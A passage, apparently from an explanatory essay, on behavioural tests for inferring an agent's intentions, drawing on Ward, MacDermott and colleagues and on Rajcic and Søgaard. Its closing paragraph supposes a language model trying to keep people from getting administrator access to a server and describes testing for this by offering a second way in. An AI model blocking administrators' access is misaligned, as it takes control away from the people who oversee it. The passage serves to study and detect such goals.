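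*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of test into a definition of intention. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Similarly, a thermostat stops heating if a stove warms the room, while a heater that is stuck on keeps heating.

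Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's beliefs if the agent still maximizes expected utility after each such change and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. The proof doesn't cover a maxmin bettor, but the test still gives the right answer in the urn example. If we promise the bettor the prize whether they bet on red or on black, they no longer have a reason to prefer red, because a guaranteed prize involves no ambiguity.

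Tests like these can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation we can arrange. But an observer rarely needs to know a goal in full detail, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. One of their examples is a language model that may be trying to keep people from getting administrator access to a server. An observer could test this by giving the administrators a second way into a simulated server and seeing whether the model blocks that too.
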